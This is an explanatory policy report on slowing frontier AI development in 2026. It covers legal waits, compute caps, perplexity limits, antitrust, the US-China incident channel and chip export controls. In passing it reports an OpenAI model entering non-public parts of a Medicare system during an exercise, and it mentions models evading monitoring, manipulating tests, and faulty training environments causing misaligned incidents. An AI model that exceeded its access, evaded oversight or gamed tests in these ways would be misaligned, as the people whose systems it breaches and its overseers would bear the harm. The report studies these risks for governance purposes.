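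A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. If a company kept to Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. It is presumably so short because a company that keeps doing research starts the late run with better methods and soon makes up the lost time.

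In these results, a wait delays the first milestone by roughly the length of the wait and the second by a little under twice that. If the same proportion held for longer waits, which it may not, a wait of about seven months would delay the second milestone by a year.

These figures are all medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. He describes his assumptions about the legal wait as generous. He assumes it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Congress is very unlikely to pass such a law by January, so the real delay would probably be shorter. The group favours a much stronger slowdown, and low estimates support its case, but it calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values it as practice.

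### Capping the computing power for research

Lifland prefers an AI R&D compute cap, which limits how much computing power a developer may use for AI research rather than for serving customers. In its August paper, the AI Futures Project suggested that a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

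A regulator would measure how the company divides its computing power. This is one of three measures Anthropic has proposed for showing the public how AI development is going; the others are AI's share of the research and the oversight of AI agents. A cap on all capability research would also close the loophole seen at OpenAI in August, when most of the computing power freed by restrictions on Astra went to developing other models.

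A company could cheat by renting computing power to a friendly outside firm, counting it as customer use, and then buying back the training data the firm produced with it. It could also train on its own customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and rely on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties. It considers safety research harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company understands its own work far better than a regulator does. It would therefore require the company to publish the results and most of the code. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less useful.

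A fixed cap also causes most of its delay early, while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with safety research. Progress could also jump when the cap ends, because the computing power kept out of research could return immediately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover call this kind of build-up an "overhang" and find some version of it in almost every proposal for slowing AI.

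### Asking companies to prove safety

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator could require a good enough safety case before letting a company proceed. According to Lifland, Amodei leans this way, seeing more promise in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety than in capping the computing power used for research.

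In principle, a limit on risk is the best targeted, because it restrains companies only where they create danger. A company that found a safer but less efficient design would have a reason to use it, whereas under a compute cap it would only fall behind. In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run version would be ideal, with independent assessors estimating each company's risk and the government setting a maximum.

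The group's worked example shows how hard it would be to choose that maximum. The group supposed that racing at full speed carried a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, this meant an average risk of about 1% per company per month, which adds up to about 42% over 18 months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The inputs are invented for illustration, but a government that took them seriously would have to officially approve a takeover risk of around 1% per company per month.

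The regulator would rely on assessors' judgement, which companies could influence by lobbying the assessors or controlling the evidence they see. A government could also use vague standards to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies equally to everyone. By December the AI Futures Project had concluded that safety cases were not currently the right way to pace AI. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

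### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders want to limit capability more directly. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure intelligence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

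Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower scores are better. Pachocki argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so this one number could show that new abilities are coming before anyone knows what to test for.

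*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

Recent progress shows how often they might have to renegotiate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the log-perplexity OpenAI had measured on a fixed set of its own code that the models had not trained on. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. An improvement of 0.02, the width of Pachocki's window, would have taken 11 months at the old rate and takes about seven weeks at the new one.

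Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but saw three drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

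Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would give zero probability to any word containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with a subtler one, or with an honest change of method that happened to raise perplexity.

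Kaplan's third objection is that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also argues that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train models, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes.

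Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic closer to any limit. This gives Kaplan's company some interest in the outcome, but Kaplan's objections do not depend on this distortion, and measuring loss per character would remove it. Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still support a perplexity limit. They argue that it would be a start, that limits on reinforcement learning could follow, and that people would probably notice the worst cheating. They would also want an independent adjudicator, which Pachocki did not specify.

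Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last comes closest to what a limit on RSI is meant to restrict, but it may be the hardest to measure. METR studied this question at Anthropic with unusually good access, and found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

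### Why companies might need a law

If the heads of the main companies all want to slow down, they could in theory agree to do it, but Martin sees a Prisoner's Dilemma among them. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. AI stocks fell after the September statements, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Parekh notes, though, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay.

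American competition law makes an agreement risky even if the companies trust one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds as illegal without hearing any justification. A promise by competitors to restrict output is a classic example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause closely resembles such a promise, because rivals would promise not to develop or release products.

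The commitments, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties for leaving that would make a pause credible would also make it legally dangerous, because they are evidence of an agreement. A safety defence might not help. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Felstead warned in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of such cases could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

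Anthropic can keep its 14-day wait with little legal risk because it is acting alone, but a longer wait that depended on OpenAI doing the same would be riskier. A statute requiring the wait would remove most of that risk, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Smaller changes could also help. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March that Congress could protect safety cooperation as it already protects the sharing of information about cyberattacks, or that federal agencies could issue guidance. Guidance would be quicker, but it would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

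### Too weak, or too convenient

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Amodei is offering almost nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity only 84 extra days. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

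Häggström's figure assumes that no useful work happens during the waits, so that each one delays the end by its full length. Lifland's model, in which other work continues, gives a delay of about four weeks, so Häggström overestimated the delay. He also demands a unilateral stop. The usual reply, which Felstead quotes from Anthropic, is that stopping "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but it is less convincing against a unilateral wait of 30 days instead of 14, since Anthropic has shown that it can absorb a six-week delay to its next model.

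Lifland thinks the legal wait is a good first step but wants it to be longer. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and he would pause AI R&D as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful development can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. A wait of a few months at the right moment could help a great deal if Amodei is right, but would be far too short if Lifland is.

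David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Large companies can afford evaluators, audits and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can, and a speed limit may protect whoever is ahead when it begins. But the law would apply to frontier models, so most of the direct costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Amodei also rejects two protections that an industry writing its own rules would normally want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Capture will be easier to judge from the law's details, such as who licenses the evaluators and who decides which models count as significantly more capable.

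### How long one country can hold back

Any national limit uses up the country's lead, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead of China and a limit slows its progress to a fraction *f* of full speed, while China continues as before. China catches up after

L / (1 − f)

months. With a lead of six months, an American slowdown to 80% of full speed could last 30 months, a slowdown to half speed could last 12, and a complete halt could last 6. In every case the United States has given up exactly six months of progress by the time China draws level. A milder limit lasts longer but gains no more time in total.

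In August the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. It expected China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy. On this estimate, domestic pacing can gain at most about a year. The legal wait that Amodei proposes would delay the later of Lifland's milestones by 3.5 to 5 months. That is within most estimates of the lead but would use up a large part of it. A rule strict enough to gain two years would use up more than the whole lead.

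The American lead over China could grow. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and endorses three bills that Mowshowitz also supports. Stronger security could help too. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race ahead, China might steal the most capable models. A slower schedule that gave companies time to secure their systems could leave the United States further ahead than a race would. China might also regulate its own developers for its own safety.

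Congress could write the limit so that it lapsed if China came close to catching up. This would address the main domestic objection, and Democrats, who according to Parekh take control of both houses in January, could offer the clause to sceptical Republicans. Trump could still veto the law. Beijing would also know that it could end American restraint at any time by speeding up. In the two-state game, that gives a government that would rather race little incentive to hold back.

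A national limit may still make an international one easier to reach. It would train evaluators, expose loopholes and let the United States propose a rule it already applied to its own companies. The AI Futures Project thinks that an international agreement, such as its own Plan A, could gain years or even decades. Such an agreement would be harder to set up than a national limit, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on who does the auditing, and each would probably demand more access than a domestic regulator needs. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

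## The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China had already begun talks on AI when Amodei published his proposed law. The Institute for Progress wants to use these talks for joint guidelines. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments have confirmed in writing that they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel through which each could warn the other of AI incidents. Neither step limits what a developer may build. The leaders and their officials also spoke of guardrails and human control, but much of this appears in only one side's account.

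### From Beijing to Washington

In mid-May Trump became the first American president to visit China since 2017. The White House's fact sheet on the trip, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. The two governments also agreed at the summit to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Their officials had last held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

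Former American officials told Chow in July that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect may help persuade a sceptical Congress, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control, where a state hesitates to reveal information that its rival can use.

The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations led by the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The official Chinese report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in its headline but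 gives it only one sentence, at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

The advantage of using the trade talks was that the negotiators, already in their eighth round, knew one another and reported to leaders who cared about the outcome. The drawback is that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt work on AI safety. Economic officials would also need help from technical and military experts to decide what counts as a dangerous AI incident.

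In public, Trump played down any prospect of limits on AI. On the morning of 24 September, he wrote that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was also China's position (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026). By contrast, Xi said at the White House that day that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). Meanwhile, the two governments were quietly discussing guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

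### What both governments put in writing

The White House released its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua published the Chinese account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on Saturday. AI was the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese account.

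According to both accounts, the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

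The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and reported that both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua called it AI throughout and mentioned no such agreement. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American wording does not mean that the leaders made a pact about systems that outperform humans. But if the governments ever turn these texts into rules, they will have to settle whether "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" are the same thing.

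The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported.

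### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the two countries were creating a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

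Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where leaders had gathered for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese record of the meeting, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI should always remain under human control. Trump, according to the same record, called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The record contains no agreement on AI, although the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

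American accounts of the meeting were more ambitious. Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither report is a strong source, and neither sets out what the guardrails would require.

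On 20 November Bessent told CNBC about another understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". Only the first wording would stop a drone from choosing a target by itself in a small engagement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work.

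Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more military activity, but it rests on one official's account in a television interview. Both concern how states use AI in war, so a state could keep to either while letting AI build its own successors.

The table compares the two sides' public positions after Shenzhen.

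| Point | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In the September fact sheet | In the September list |
| Channel for incidents | In the September fact sheet | In the September list |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Agreed by both leaders, according to the fact sheet | Not in the September list, which uses "AI" |
| Checks on models before release | On the expected agenda, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |
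| Human control over AI in general | "Human authority over consequential decisions" on the expected agenda | Stated by Xi in September and November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in the official record of Shenzhen |
| Joint safety rules | Wanted by both leaders, according to Trump | Not in the official record of Shenzhen |

Official records of such meetings are selective, so an omission does not prove that nothing happened. But a government can more easily abandon a promise it never published, and the other side has no text to hold it to.

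At the same gathering, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported his reason, that regulation could hamper innovation. This need not contradict his remarks about working with Xi, because he may, like Kratsios, accept an understanding between two powers while rejecting a worldwide regime. If so, Washington would be most likely to accept an agreement with very few parties, which Poirier and Hoffman's evidence on treaties also supports. Such an agreement would still need terms, and Trump has not publicly named a limit on AI development that he would accept.

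### What an incident channel can do

The channel addresses a real danger. EconoTimes reported that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might have concluded that the US government had ordered the intrusion, because it came from an American company's computers.

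For a warning to prevent such a mistake, the developer must notice what its model has done and tell its own government. Officials must then decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and their counterparts must believe them. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The September accord between Trump and the AI companies does not legally require the companies to report incidents to the government.

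A simple calculation shows why these details matter. Suppose China detects an intrusion by an American AI system and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and would falsely claim an accident in 20% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls from 50% to

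(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

If no warning arrives, the probability rises to 80%. The channel therefore helps Beijing tell the two cases apart. But if American companies notice or report so few accidents that Washington warns of only 30%, a warning lowers the probability only to 40%, and silence raises it only to about 53%. If Washington would be equally likely to send a warning in either case, Beijing would learn nothing from one.

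A government also puts itself at a disadvantage by being candid, because a warning reveals that one of its companies has a system capable of breaking into foreign networks, and perhaps how the system escaped control. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe this problem in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). Reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the disadvantages fall on whoever reports it, who may also expose weaknesses to attackers.

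Even a channel that worked perfectly would not limit computing power, model capabilities or the use of AI in AI research, so it would not itself slow development. It would involve no inspections or penalties, because the governments would only be expected to warn each other. In the two-state game, cooperation requires assurance that the rival is not racing, and the channel would provide little of it. The channel might have an indirect effect, since a series of frightening alerts could raise both governments' estimates of the danger.

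### The hotline of 1963

Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to create it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It was a teletype line rather than a telephone, because written messages left less room for misunderstanding. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, to explain their intentions and naval movements to each other.

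The hotline did not slow the arms race. The superpowers' combined stock of nuclear weapons roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing to the hotline, but they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so the hotline can hardly have been the cause. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, nine years after the hotline.

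In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accident or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. Officials therefore knew what to report, and a possible nuclear detonation is fairly easy to recognise. AI incidents are much harder to classify, and the US-China AI channel lacks a comparable agreement. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have not agreed which incidents they should report or how the other side should react to a report. He feared that one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

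After setting up their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to agree on a list of nuclear accidents to report to each other. AI is changing too quickly for the American and Chinese governments to take that long, but they can borrow from the Cold War agreements.

### How far China's statements show policy

In September, Xi said in front of Trump that AI must stay under human control, and he chose to repeat the point in front of him in November. No other Chinese source has equal authority. Taken literally, his September wording would rule out full RSI. But he did not mention self-improvement or give a test for whether people are in control, so a Chinese company could claim to comply by having staff approve each step.

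Beijing also gives up little at present by supporting human control. Its call for governance through the United Nations appeals to countries that feel excluded from AI, and Washington has already said it is opposed, so China is unlikely to have to accept the intrusive rules that such a system might need. Xi may still be sincere, but a state that feared losing control of AI would say the same things as one that wanted to look responsible. An offer to accept inspection would be much better evidence that China has that fear.

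In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", a sign that the Party takes the idea of runaway progress seriously enough to discuss it. The article also makes it hard to claim that only American researchers think about the subject. But *Qiushi* publishes essays by officials and scholars as well as Party leaders' speeches, and an essay does not commit the government to a policy. A published regulation or a negotiating position would be stronger evidence that the Party takes the idea seriously.

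Some Chinese companies are openly trying to build self-improving systems. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud computing conference that human-level AI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans. He described three stages of development and called the last one "self-iteration". A speech to customers and investors is partly advertising, so it is better evidence of ambition than of technical progress. The speech is not government policy, but Alibaba is subject to Chinese law, and nothing in the published outcomes of the summits would require the company to change course.

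These sources fit Rendall and colleagues' view that China has not committed itself to a race for superintelligence, but they fit equally well with a government that worries about losing control and still expects its companies to keep up with American ones. Each government can point to the other's companies as a reason not to restrain its own. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

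### A first step or a substitute

Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, recommended that they find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore other agreements. It hoped these steps would allow humans to keep control of AI despite the competition. The summits produced a forum but no public definition of an urgent safety concern.

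*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how talks could lead to limits. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries will not agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. But she thinks neither benefits from losing control of a system that can replicate itself or speed up the development of its successors. She proposes that they negotiate over when to slow down rather than how fast to develop AI. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and would slow or pause specified kinds of development if those signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up.

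Her warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Brakes tied to these signs would limit RSI directly and would require less of a skeptical government than Amodei's call for global coordination on pacing. A government that rates the danger as low could sign because it would expect the brakes never to apply.

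The plan depends on measuring the signs, and METR found automated research hard to measure even with privileged access to Anthropic. Total computing power may also be a misleading measure, because a company could shift capacity between projects, as OpenAI did in August, without an unusual increase in the total. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying becomes the rational choice, and the calculation for the two-state game supports her in principle. But the 2026 talks have not produced any inspectors or penalties.

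Zhang and Du expect less from diplomacy. They argue that the United States can benefit from cooperating on safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its AI development. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software, supply chains and third countries. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

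This reading fits the outcomes best. The incident channel is the kind of narrow measure that Zhang and Du have in mind, and Trump could accept it without giving up his opposition to guardrails. This reading also explains how the governments could agree just four months after the Beijing summit, since neither had to give up anything that would help it compete. For the same reason, the agreement is little evidence of whether they would accept a real limit. The United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that cooperation on incidents has not eased the wider rivalry.

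A few days before the September talks, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but added "Don't count them out either." The title's forecast has held so far, since none of the three summits produced a published commitment to slow AI. The qualification is harder to judge after only a few months, but leaders who meet regularly can change course quickly after a shock, and a working channel would give them somewhere to start.

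The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November, but as of 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, leaving less time for AI. A shared written definition of a reportable incident would be a modest result, but it would show more progress towards enforceable limits than a third statement about human control.

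## Using chips, trade and threats to force an agreement

The United States and China agreed at their 2026 summits to talk about AI risks but accepted no limits on AI development. Some writers think countries will accept limits only under pressure. The United States could restrict China's supply of computing power until China agreed to slow down. Alternatively, each country could threaten to sabotage any project that might give the other a decisive lead. Both kinds of pressure require less trust than a voluntary treaty, but either could convince the country being pressured that it needs to develop AI faster.

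### Why China would refuse second place

After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American models in early 2025, Goldstein and Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that the rational American response was to collaborate. By October 2026, they thought Washington must also be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal, because China would not accept a pacing deal that kept it permanently in second place (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026).

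Equal pacing may look unfair to China. If China were six months behind and both countries slowed to half speed, it would need 12 months instead of six to reach the current American level, and it would have given up its chance to overtake the United States. A common ceiling on capability would suit China better, because it could keep advancing until it caught up. American negotiators would presumably like a ceiling less for the same reason.

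Under the proposal, the United States would not throttle trade, most obviously in advanced chips, and in exchange China would accept slower AI development in both countries. China would also face less danger from an uncontrolled race. It might still want more, and one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the United States could offer access to the previous generation of AI models or a direct share of the benefits of American growth.

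### Threats and assurances

Throttling would penalize a government for refusing to make an agreement, whereas the penalties in the two-state game were for breaking one. The table illustrates the bargain with invented payoffs.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing deal | 7: less danger, and it keeps its lead | 4: less danger, but it stays second |
| No deal | 5: it races from in front | 5: it races with a chance of overtaking |
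| No deal, with throttling | 4: a bigger lead, but lost sales and retaliation | 3: slower and more expensive progress |

China prefers no deal to a deal, by 5 to 4. If it were certain that refusal would bring throttling, it would compare 4 with 3 and sign. But it cannot be certain, and it must also consider whether Washington would throttle its trade even after a deal. Let *q* be the probability of throttling if China refuses and *r* the probability if it signs. Throttling costs China 2 points in either case, so signing is worth 4 − 2r and refusing is worth 5 − 2q. China signs if

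q − r > 1/2

If *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2, the difference is 0.7 and China signs. If *r* rises to 0.6, the difference falls to 0.3 and China refuses, although the threat is as credible as before. An American concession worth half a point to China would lower the required difference to 0.25, and China would then sign. A concession worth slightly more than one point would make the threat unnecessary.

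A threat therefore needs a believable promise to stop once there is a deal, and it is hard to make both the threat and the promise believable. With the payoffs in the table, throttling leaves the United States one point worse off than doing nothing, so Beijing might suspect a bluff. An American hawk who wants a bigger lead for its own sake would put the value of throttling above 5. A government with that view would certainly carry out the threat, but China would have little reason to believe the promise.

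### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

The United States already restricts the most important trade, which is in advanced computing equipment. Since November 2023 it has required licences to export this equipment to companies headquartered in China. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed that the requirement also covers their subsidiaries in other countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

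The US government has not always used these controls as bargaining power. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China better chips, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he seemed to have received nothing in return. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials judge exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default. Exporters must show, among other things, that American customers have enough supply.

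Chinese developers could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule against this on 15 November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

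- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or a few other places.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.
- Factories that make advanced chips for outside designers have fewer ways to show that a design falls outside the controls.

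The first change controls the hardware in the data centre rather than the customer's connection to it. The June directive to Anthropic raised doubts about whether remote access counts as an export, and this change may avoid some of them.

How much the rule hurts Chinese developers will depend on enforcement. In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026) considers the new controls the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes but finds that significant ones remain.

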